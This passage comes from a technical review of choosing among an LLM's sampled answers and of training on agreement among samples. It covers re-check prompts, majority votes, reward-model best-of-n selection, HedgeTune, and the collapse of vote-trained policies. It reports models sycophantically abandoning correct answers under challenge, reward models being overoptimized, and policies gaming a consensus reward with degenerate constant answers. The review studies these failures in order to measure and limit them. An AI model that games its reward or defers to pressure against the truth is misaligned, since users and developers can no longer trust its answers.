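Raising the token limit from 96 to 1,024 mainly increased the number of wrong answers the model fixed. The share of right answers it abandoned changed much less, and on ARC-Challenge it was 3.6% for Qwen3-4B at both limits. Surviving the re-check also became a better sign that an answer was correct. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's surviving answers were barely more accurate than its first answers at 96 tokens, at about 67%, but at least 75% were correct at 1,024 tokens.

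The gain may come mostly from the reasoning rather than the challenge. Lee read the first answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the model had no chance to reason in writing until its long reply to the challenge. Lee did not test a model that gets 1,024 tokens to reason before its first answer and is not challenged afterwards. If that model did as well, the re-check would only be making up for a weak first prompt, much as in the concept-writing task.

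The earlier results fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues' models had already explained their reasoning on GSM8K before the review, and the review did not help. Sharma and colleagues found a clear drop in accuracy on every question set except AQuA, where the assistants first answered without written reasoning and the challenge led them to write some. A reasoning-trained policy should gain less than Lee's models did, because most of its sampled responses already contain long reasoning, but Lee did not test one. Lee also tested only one wording of the challenge, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

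Lee also examined the models' internal states to test whether one tendency to change answers explained both abandoning right answers and fixing wrong ones. A classifier trained only to predict which wrong answers a model would fix also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but only when replies were cut short. With full replies, it added nothing beyond the model's initial confidence. In another test, Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activations to stop it from giving in, and had it answer without reasoning. The share of right answers abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers fixed fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Adjusting a model this way would improve survival rates without improving its accuracy.

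### The wording and layout of the challenge

Small details of the re-check prompt can also reverse a result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections made before a model answers with objections made afterwards. SycEval's developers found more sycophancy when the objection came first and attributed the difference to timing. But in the two mildest of the benchmark's four versions, only the early objection named a specific alternative answer.

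Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that ended on that answer by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, models gave in less to the early objection than to the late one in three of the five combinations of model and task format, the opposite of SycEval's result.

The second problem was the position of the formatting instruction. Gupta and colleagues moved it from the objection to the original question and compared the results on the same 36 questions. After the move, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters abandoned its correct answers 19.0 points more often, while a Qwen3 model with 4 billion did so 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions. In a free-form test with identical wording, the move made a Llama model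 abandon its correct answers 5.1 points less often and had no effect on Qwen3.

Reply length may explain part of this. When the objection included an instruction to answer with one letter, the Llama model's median reply was a single character, and the model gave in 80.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% when the prompt contained no format instruction. When the instruction was in the question instead, the median reply was 284 characters. Asking for "just the letter" to make parsing easier may therefore remove the reasoning that Lee found so useful. Gupta and colleagues tested only small open models on one benchmark, so the size of these effects elsewhere is unknown.

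Naming an answer also affects commercial models. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 MMLU questions, with and without a student's suggested answer. The largest changes were for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, whose accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the student named the right option and fell by 15 points when the student named a wrong one. A review prompt that mentions another sample's answer ("another attempt got 24") therefore partly tests whether the policy copies it.

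In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) used 200 trivia questions to test the effect of challenging a model's answer separately from the effect of suggesting an answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first answered 119 correctly. The table shows how four follow-up messages changed those answers.

| Follow-up message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 5 | 0 |
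| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |

The bare challenge made the model abandon 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones. Unless the model also changed more than 60% of its wrong answers, surviving the challenge would be evidence that an answer was wrong. The polite request did little harm but was nearly useless as a filter, since 58% to 63% of the surviving answers were correct, depending on whether reworded wrong answers count as survivors, compared with 59.5% of the original answers. Tran asked for brief answers, so the model had little room to reason in any of the four cases.

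### Why some answers are hard to dislodge

A model can also keep an answer because of the text around it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations with eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replaced the model's first answer with text ranging from a bare verdict to a long rationale, then asked for the answer again without challenging it. On moral questions, the models changed their answers less often when the earlier text contained more prose.

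Longer answers also held up slightly better when a user stated the opposite opinion. Across nine models, that opinion had 3.1 points less effect when the verdict came with a rationale than when it was given alone. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, provided much of the same protection. Selecting answers that survive re-checking may therefore favor long responses, one of the faults that selection without a reward model was supposed to avoid.

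A detailed but wrong derivation can also make a model less likely to abandon an error. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic derivations with one corrupted step. When the user disputed the answer, the model gave up these wrong answers 29 to 41 points less often than wrong answers stated without a derivation. It still corrected many of them, and on new problems, the effect of correct derivations in helping the model keep correct answers was uncertain.

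An answer's survival after re-checking is also misleading if the user's original prompt suggested a wrong answer and most samples already repeat it, because the surviving answer may be the user's own.

### Separating doubt from deference

A policy shows real doubt if the re-check makes it change wrong answers more often than right ones. If it changes both about equally often, or right ones more often, it is deferring to the challenge. The flip rate, or overall share of changed answers, cannot distinguish these cases. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built on "Are you sure?" prompts, treats keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one as separate requirements, and Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the rates for right and wrong answers separately.

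The first requirement for a test of re-checking is to challenge right and wrong answers equally, which takes an answer key. If the selector challenges only answers that look doubtful, the test cannot measure how many correct answers the model would have abandoned when challenged.

The second is a control without the challenge. Huang and Zhang replay the same conversation with only the challenging line removed, because models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. On the longest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of cases. Suppose a policy changes 5% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones when asked again without a challenge, and 20% and 30% after a challenge. The challenge raises both rates by 15 points, so the gap between them stays at 10 points and the challenge adds no information about which answers are wrong.

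In the same study, two models behaved very differently on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under a mild challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Of the replies with calculations, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When it replied to that opinion without showing a calculation, it switched sides 98% of the time. Whether a reply recalculates is therefore a useful clue to its reliability, but only on tasks where the work is visible.

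Results for one phrasing may not carry over to another. A user's opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini change its moral judgments 38 points more often than in the control, while a hedged dispute raised the rate by only 5 points. The rankings of ten models under the two types of message were almost unrelated. The effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own samples were split than where they all agreed, which is another reason to measure survival within each question.

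A review prompt should be neutral and name no alternative answer, so that it doesn't pressure the model to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that only express disagreement from messages that supply new information, such as a reference note. A policy should keep its answer when it gets the first kind and take the second kind into account. A tester can send both, because a policy that ignores even good evidence will also have a high survival rate.

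Using a fresh context goes further by removing the conversation altogether, as when the selector asks for P(True) in a new chat. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such method, in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing context that might bias it. The paper's own method instead keeps the same model and has it write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message.

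Asking the original question again in a fresh chat is a weaker check. It corrected none of 81 persistent errors in Tran's test, but Tran always took the most probable next token, so the model was almost certain to repeat its answer. With random sampling, a fresh chat produces another sample, which a selector can add to a vote.

Because every review uses extra calls, a re-check has to be more accurate than that vote to be worthwhile. Huang and colleagues tested a related method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's answers on GSM8K. With nine responses, this debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

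## How many samples to draw, and how the signals compare with a reward model

A ranking of signals at one n may not hold at another, because extra samples affect votes and top-scorer selection differently. They make a vote more likely to return the policy's most common answer, but when the selector keeps the highest-scoring response, they keep raising the score a response needs to win.

### Why a vote levels off

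Let γ be the margin of the most common answer, meaning its probability minus that of the runner-up, and let A be the number of possible answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote of n samples returns the most common answer with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)·exp(−nγ²/2).

If a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the margin γ is 0.2 and the formula guarantees 95% certainty at n = 150. The bound is loose, since by direct calculation about 65 samples are enough. But it correctly implies that halving the margin roughly quadruples the samples needed. Once n is large enough for most questions, further samples change almost nothing.

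The accuracy of the vote then settles at the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one. That share is hard to predict from the accuracy of one sample. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) calculates its possible range for two-answer votes from the accuracy of one sample and the chance that two samples are both right. If these are 70% and 60%, the limit can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For example, the policy might always be right on half of the questions, always wrong on a tenth, and right about half the time on the remaining 40%. A large vote gets all of that 40% right if the policy is right slightly more than half the time on them, and all of them wrong if it is right slightly less often.

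A perfect scorer would need only one correct sample in the pool. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives the number of samples required when the correct answer leads the best wrong one by a margin Δ, which is proportional to 1/Δ² for voting and 1/Δ for best-of-n selection. By its formulas, if the margin is 0.1, about 600 samples are enough for voting to have a 95% chance of success, and about 60 are enough for best-of-n. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), more varied samples help best-of-n selection, because any correct response is useful, but can hurt a vote if the added variety makes a wrong answer the most common.

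Real scorers are imperfect, and their errors matter more as n grows. As in the earlier example, the expected top score of normally distributed scores rises from 1.77 standard deviations above the mean at n = 16 to 3.24 at n = 1,000. Yu and colleagues prove that if quality is normally distributed, even a selector that knew each response's true quality would gain at only this rate. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 therefore raises the best possible gain by 83% but takes about 60 times as much computation. As n grows, an imperfect scorer also picks its winners from a smaller and less tested top fraction of responses.

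### Self-certainty, votes and their combinations

Kang and colleagues ran several selection rules on the same responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | MATH, n = 8 | MATH, n = 64 | GSM8K, n = 8 | GSM8K, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response with a readable answer | 49.1 | 49.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
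| Highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9 | 64.1 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9 | 32.9 | – | – |
| Universal self-consistency | 54.7 | – | 87.3 | 85.7 |

Self-certainty was still improving at n = 64, so these curves show no overoptimization. But on MATH, increasing n from 8 to 64 added 2.1 points to self-certainty and 4.8 to the vote. On the reasoning model that Kang and colleagues tested in a single trial, the vote's lead grew from 0.4 points at n = 4 to 2.7 at n = 16 and 3.5 at n = 64.

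The fall from 46.9% to 32.9% comes from a few confident outliers, as explained earlier, and these become likely quickly as the number of one-off wrong answers grows. Suppose that the correct answer appears many times and its average score stays one standard deviation above the mean for wrong answers. Each wrong answer that appears only once has a 16% chance of beating that average. The chance that at least one does is 40% with three such answers and 93% with 15. Choosing the single highest-scoring response is safer than choosing the answer with the best average, because a common answer has many responses that could score highest, and averaging removes that advantage.

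The rank-weighted vote also limits outliers. The selector ranks the n responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r a weight of (n − r + 1)^p. With p = 0 this is a majority vote, and as p grows it approaches keeping only the top response. At n = 64 and p = 1.2, the value in the table, the top response holds only about 3% of the total weight, so it cannot win alone. The rank-weighted vote beat a plain vote on MATH by 0.3 points at n = 8 and 0.7 at n = 64, but showed no gain on GSM8K at n = 64. Kang and colleagues tried several values of p on these same questions, and the best value depended on n, so part of the gain may come from choosing p well. With p = 2, accuracy on MATH at n = 64 was 60.0%, below the plain vote.

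Universal self-consistency lost 1.7 points on GSM8K between n = 8 and n = 64, while counting votes on the same responses gained 1.6. Long prompts probably cause the loss, since Chen and colleagues saw a smaller loss at n = 16. MATH has no figure at n = 64 because over 20% of the prompts did not fit in the model's context window.

Self-certainty is more clearly useful in programming, where no two responses match exactly, so voting cannot work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, it beat universal self-consistency with both models tested, and it improved as n grew. It still scored far below a selector that knows which programs are correct. Kang and colleagues compare its scaling to that of reward models, but they did not run a reward model.

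### Reward models and votes on the same samples

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison at n = 128 with two public reward models, ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) and GRM (3 billion). The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The last column is the paper's own method, described below, using GRM's scores.

| Policy | Majority vote | Highest ArmoRM score | Highest GRM score | Majority-of-the-Bests |
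|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 51.6% | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.9% | 52.2% | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 70.0% |

The vote beat the reward model by 2.5 to 9.1 points for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma, it nearly tied with ArmoRM and lost to GRM by 2 points. Results on other subjects were closer. With the Qwen policy and GRM, the vote won by 3.5 points on chemistry questions, and the reward model won by 0.5 to 1.5 points on GSM8K, a second set of maths problems and commonsense questions. Most of these gaps are small relative to the standard errors of about 1 point. Neither reward model specialises in checking maths, and Kang and colleagues cite studies in which well-trained reward models beat majority voting.

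Rakhsha and colleagues also explain why drawing more samples did not make up for the reward models' errors. On one maths question, a single Qwen sample was right 30% of the time, and selecting by ArmoRM's score picked a correct answer less than 80% of the time however many samples they drew, because some wrong answers score as high as right ones. For about 175 of 500 maths problems, best-of-64 selection had between a 10% and 90% chance of picking a correct response, so a second run with new samples can easily give a different answer.

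Majority-of-the-Bests, the method from Rakhsha and colleagues, draws many random subsets from the 128 responses, with replacement, keeps the top-scoring response in each subset and returns the most frequent answer among those winners. With subsets of 11, roughly the square root of 128, the response with the highest score overall appears in only about 8% of subsets, so a single overrated response gets few votes. A correct answer gets many votes if responses that give it often score highest in their subsets. The method improved on plain best-of-n selection in 25 of 30 combinations of policy, reward model and question set. It needs only a ranking, so self-certainty or P(True) could replace the reward model, though they tested only reward models.

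Simply adding up scores is less reliable. A vote weighted by GRM's scores reached 54.9% on the commonsense questions, compared with 76.2% for a plain vote. One possible cause is negative scores, which penalize a common answer more times than a rare one. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by using exponential weights, which are always positive.

The result is similar with few samples. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) drew five answers to each AIME 2025 problem (a high-school maths competition) from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. Majority voting was right 85.4% of the time, against at most 82.9% for self-certainty, reward models, model judges and a random pick. A selector that always found a correct answer when there was one would have scored 91.0%. Majority voting's 2.5-point lead is suggestive at best, because the set has 30 problems and the two-sigma intervals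 overlap.

A scorer trained to detect correctness does not clearly beat a vote either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a vote with a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. On TriviaQA with a Qwen policy and n = 32, the probe scored 77.8% and the vote 77.1%. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe scored 0.9 points higher than the vote on one and 3.4 and 0.3 points lower on the others. Both methods gained almost nothing between n = 16 and n = 32, although the share of TriviaQA questions with at least one correct sample rose from 86.0% to 87.9%.

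The comparison changes when the scorer is much stronger than the policy. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani et al., 2025) tested models that answer questions about images. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, it compared selecting answers by vote, by the policy's own token probabilities, and by the grades of a verifier, Gemini 2.

| Policy | One answer with reasoning | Own token probabilities | Verifier | Majority vote |
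|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Mulberry-8B | 39.0% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.2% | 41.9% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | – | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | – | 43.8% | 38.6% |

The verifier beat the policy's own probabilities for all three open models and beat the vote for four of the five policies. For InternVL, every kind of selection did worse than a single answer. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 210 questions, so the small gaps for the open models come from only a few questions. The gains of about 5 points for Gemini and Claude are more reliable. However, Gemini was in effect judging answers from its own model family, so its result is an example of self-judging as much as of outside verification.

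Ahmadpour and colleagues tested the same three open models without a commercial verifier on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images. The vote beat best-of-n selection by 4 to 7 points for those models, but best-of-n selection won by 1.4 points for Gemini and 4.3 for a GPT model. A vote is therefore a sensible default when answers can be matched and the available scorer is about as weak as the policy. A strong verifier can beat a vote, but the developer then has to check the verifier for the faults that model judges share with reward models.

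### Ensembles of reward models

A developer who does use a reward model can make its errors harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

combined score = average − λ × variance,

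where λ sets the size of the penalty. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and proxies as small as 7 million. They also mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs, to match how often people disagree.

They tested best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500. The gold score did not decline with either the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. The average also avoided a decline with clean labels, but it overoptimized with noisy labels, since one badly wrong model can still raise the average. At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. The single model's score had already fallen from its peak by then, so these gains are little evidence of what to expect at n = 16.

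For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it without a small KL penalty. They also do not correct errors that all their models share. The five models had the same pretrained base and were trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the data. If all five add half a point for length, the lowest score still includes that half point, and it creates no difference between the scores. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, similarly says in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking."

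The same method could apply to a policy's own signals, for example by taking the lower of a response's ranks by self-certainty and P(True). But both signals come from the same policy, so their errors are likely to overlap even more.

### Penalties for straying from the other samples

Another approach is to keep the reward model but discount responses that are unusual for the policy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which, with a quarter of the labels wrong, best-of-n selection got worse once n exceeded 16. Jinnai and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, address this by adding the minimum Bayes risk score to the reward, so that the selector keeps the response with the highest

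reward + β × average similarity to the other samples.

Scoring each response by its reward plus β times its average similarity is best-of-n selection when β = 0 and minimum Bayes risk selection when β is very large. Suppose one response has a reward of 2.0 and an average similarity of 0.3, and another has 1.7 and 0.7. Best-of-n keeps the first, but with β = 1 the totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the selector keeps the second.

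Jinnai and colleagues first tried the KL divergence as the penalty, but it did not improve on best-of-n selection in most cases. This may be because the KL divergence of a policy that always gives one response is that response's negative log-probability. Penalizing it therefore adds the response's total log-probability to the reward, which favors short text.

The similarity term helps avoid selecting rare responses that the reward model overrates, such as the tornado answer to the sponge riddle. Like a vote, though, it disadvantages a response that avoids a fault most samples share. The developer also needs an independent measure to set β.

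*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies* and Jinnai's work treat the penalty as a way to reduce hacking at a given n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes a penalized version whose performance never falls as n grows. A limit on straying can have this effect. Suppose a selector draws n responses and picks one at random from the top eighth by score. Raising n from 64 to 6,400 locates the cut-off more precisely but does not raise it, so the expected quality stays at the average of the top eighth. This loses some of the gain from a good signal, but extra samples no longer reduce quality.

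### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the algorithm proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, leaves the signal alone and tunes how hard to select on it. It needs a pool of responses with both the signal's scores and an independent measure of quality. The program replaces each score with its rank u between 0 and 1 and estimates q(u), the average quality at that rank. The expected quality after selection is the average of q(u) weighted by n·u^(n−1), as before, and it is highest where its rate of change with n is zero:

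∫ q(u)·(1 + n log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

Because the curve has at most one turning point under Khalaf and colleagues' conditions, a simple search finds the solution.

Suppose q(u) = u − 0.5u⁵⁰. Quality rises with rank until about the 94th percentile and then drops, so the highest-scoring response is only as good as a typical one. The expected quality after selection is n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 50), which is highest at n = 11.25.

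| n | 1 | 4 | 11 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

HedgeTune would choose 11. At n = 64 the selected responses are worse than at n = 4, for 16 times the cost.

The same calculation can tune a softer rule, which keeps response i with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the rule close to a random pick, and a large λ makes it close to best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small trained reward models, 800 prompts and 12,600 responses per prompt. Tuning λ reached the maximum of the true-reward curve and stayed there as n grew. When a higher signal always went with a lower true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

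Tuning n cannot make a signal better than its peak or remove a bias present at n = 1. It also needs an independent measure, which developers often lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a model judge for this one-time calibration, but that model's faults would then affect the choice of n. The formula does not apply to votes because it assumes that each response has a fixed score.

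### A rule for choosing n

The plot of quality against n described earlier is enough to choose n for any signal. The tester uses half of the prompts to find the n with the highest quality on the independent measure. The tester then takes the smallest n whose quality is within one standard error of that peak, computing the error from per-prompt differences, and checks this n on the other half. Suppose accuracy is 60.0% at n = 1, 68.4% at n = 8, 69.2% at n = 16, 69.5% at n = 32 and 68.1% at n = 64, and the standard error of each difference from the peak is 0.6 points. The tester would choose 16, which needs half as many samples as 32 and is further from the decline at 64.

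Stopping before the peak loses little quality, because quality changes slowly there. On Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n selection, a peak at n = 64 means that 16 samples bring about 94% of the maximum gain and five bring about 75%. The chosen n should also be lower if length, list formatting or agreement with the user rises faster than the gain in quality can explain.

For a vote, the tester also measures the share of prompts in the pool on which the correct answer is the most common one. If that share is no higher than single-sample accuracy, voting will not help at any large n. Otherwise, the main drawback of a large n is the computation it takes, which the selector can reduce by drawing samples one at a time. Komiyama and colleagues stop when the evidence that the leading answer is the policy's most common one passes a threshold, or after 100 samples. On MATH-500, an average of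 three samples matched a fixed vote of 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed vote of 100. This method stops soonest on questions where the samples agree, even when they agree on a wrong answer.

When two signals perform about equally at the chosen n, the one whose curve is flatter beyond that n is safer, because misjudging the peak will then reduce performance less. The tester needs to repeat the procedure whenever the policy, the signal or the kind of prompt changes.

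For prompts with no independent measure, n should stay small, around 4, so that few of the selected responses come from the very top of the signal's ranking, where a fault could go unnoticed.

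## Training a policy on agreement among its own samples

Training on a vote can make a wrong majority permanent, because each update makes the winning answer more likely to win again.

### The training loop

Zuo and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a policy on the same unlabeled questions it has to answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe nearly the same loop under the name Self-Rewarded Training and apply it mainly to separate training questions. Each step has four parts:

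1. The policy writes a group of responses to each question in a batch.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each response that gives this answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely, and the next batch of responses comes from the changed policy.

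The size of the update depends on how each response compares with the rest of its group. In Shafayat and colleagues' version, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses. Suppose 20 of 32 responses to "What is 17 × 24?" end in 408. Each of those has an advantage of 1 − 19/31, or 0.39, and each of the other 12 has 0 − 20/31, or −0.65. If 20 responses had ended in 398 instead, the advantages would be the same and training would make that wrong answer more likely. If all 32 agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update. Many other implementations use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

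The vote adds no sampling cost, since reinforcement learning with an answer key usually draws 16 to 64 responses per question anyway.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on a large amount of mathematical text. Each training step used 16 questions with 32 responses each. They trained separate copies on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 mostly harder competition problems from the DAPO set. For comparison, they ran the same training with an answer key. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

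At its best, vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. With MATH and AIME questions, it matched training on the answer key within statistical error. With the DAPO set, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the key, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, before the policy had seen every question once, and then fell sharply. Training on the key kept improving accuracy, and the vote-trained peak was about 75% of the final accuracy it reached. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when vote training continued for more than two passes through the data.

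During the collapse, the reward jumped, accuracy on the held-out problems fell, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. The runs penalized this divergence with a weight of only 0.001, so half a point of extra reward could offset a divergence of 500, compared with about 3 for best-of-64 selection. After 1,200 steps, the policy answered a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Its responses to other questions were also strings of unrelated tokens with the answer 1.

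Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a version that is harder to spot because the reasoning can look correct when the final answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with votes over 16 responses. Accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the policy correctly worked out that preparing a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams, and on another question it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both. All the responses in each group agreed, so both answers received the full reward.

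In Rahman and colleagues' tests, vote training worked only for the maths-specialized Qwen model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward on maths questions rose while accuracy fell. Specialization evidently delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it, because the model that collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' runs was also specialized for maths.

### How a wrong majority takes over one question

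Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one with probability p. A group contains an odd number K of responses, of which C are right. Under GRPO, the group changes the log-odds of the right answer by an amount proportional to

√(C(K − C))/K,

upward if the right answer wins the vote and downward if it loses. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, use this result to study how p changes on average.

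A group with k right responses and one with K − k right responses cause changes of equal size in opposite directions. If k is more than half of K, the group with k right responses is (p/(1 − p))^(2k − K) times as likely as the other. This ratio is above 1 only if p is above one half, so the right answer gains probability on average only in that case. In groups of three with p = 0.6, the right answer gains in 43% of groups, loses in 29%, and stays the same in the other 28% because all three responses agree. With p = 0.4, it gains in 29% and loses in 43%.

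When a policy gives more than two different answers to a question, the one that is most common at the start tends to become its final answer. Further training makes that answer more common until lock-in, after which the policy's answer no longer changes.

If 40% of a fixed policy's samples are right, a selector with a good scorer can still find a right one among a few draws. Once the policy has locked in on the wrong answer, almost none of its samples are right, so no selection method can recover the right answer.

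### How one answer takes over every question

The reward in the training loop is highest when all responses to the same question agree. A policy that is always right gets the highest reward, but so does one that gives each question its own fixed wrong answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving an identical response to every prompt is also optimal under this reward.

In this failure, the policy's answer barely depends on the question, and accuracy falls to roughly the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. Lock-in on a wrong majority, by contrast, can affect one question while the policy keeps answering others correctly. The policy can also lock onto 1 for a question where none of the starting policy's samples gave that answer, because updates from other questions have made that ending more likely everywhere.

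The size and difficulty of the training set seem to affect which failure occurs. Shafayat and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The samples for nearly every problem converged on a single answer, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that a small set soon reaches full agreement and stops producing updates. In a large set, the policy keeps meeting new questions on which its samples disagree, and ending every response with the same answer is an easy way to make them agree. The incentive to do this is stronger when the questions are hard. If samples agree 30% of the time on average, answering 1 to everything more than triples the reward, but if they already agree 90% of the time, it adds little.

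A developer needs a label to detect a wrong majority on a single question, but can check without labels whether the policy is giving the same answer to every question. The check measures the share of unrelated questions in a batch that receive the most common final answer. This share should be small on problems with varied answers, and a rise toward 100% is a reason to stop training.

### Predicting which answer wins

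When two answers start close together, chance can decide which of them wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give a formula for the odds. Let ζ be the difference between the logits of the two leading answers at the start, and let η be the effective step size, which is the learning rate times a factor for how strongly an update moves that difference. In the simplest case, in which an update to one answer does not affect the others, the probability that the runner-up wins approaches

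Pr(Y > ζ/(σ√η)) as the steps get smaller,

where Y is a standard normal variable and σ measures the noise that the sampled votes add during the race. If the two answers are tied, each wins half of the time. If ζ equals σ√η, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and if ζ is twice that, 2.3%. Most of the noise that matters comes early, because once one answer leads by a clear margin, the reward widens it.

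Using a quarter of the learning rate halves √η, which would reduce the runner-up's chance in this example from 16% to 2.3%. Training with a lower learning rate is therefore more likely to preserve the policy's starting preference, which helps only if that preference is right.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers a third answer can also lower one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues account for this by adding a shift B to the formula:

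Pr(Y > (ζ + B)/(σ√η)).

Suppose the initial lead ζ is 0.1, the noise σ√η is 0.2 and the shift B is −0.3. The shift raises the runner-up's chance of winning from 31% to 84%, although the other answer starts ahead. The noise shrinks with the learning rate but the shift doesn't, so a smaller learning rate would make the runner-up even more likely to win.

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered with a single letter, and a question counted as locked in when one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, no other letter overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in. Before training, they simulated each race using measurements of the starting model. The simulation predicted the winners better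 than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, with a Brier score lower by 0.057 to 0.084 in tests on separately trained questions. The formula with the shift did almost as well as the simulation, but the formula without it predicted poorly.

Training 64 questions with shared parameters reduced how often the letter that led at the start won, from 83% without sharing to 68%.

A developer could use these predictions to put a few labels on the questions where they matter most. For the smaller Qwen model, the top answer was wrong and the second was correct on 113 of the 500 questions. The theory covers only single-token answers without written reasoning, and only training without a KL penalty. The predicted probabilities were also better at ranking outcomes than at matching their actual frequencies.

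### When wrong votes cancel

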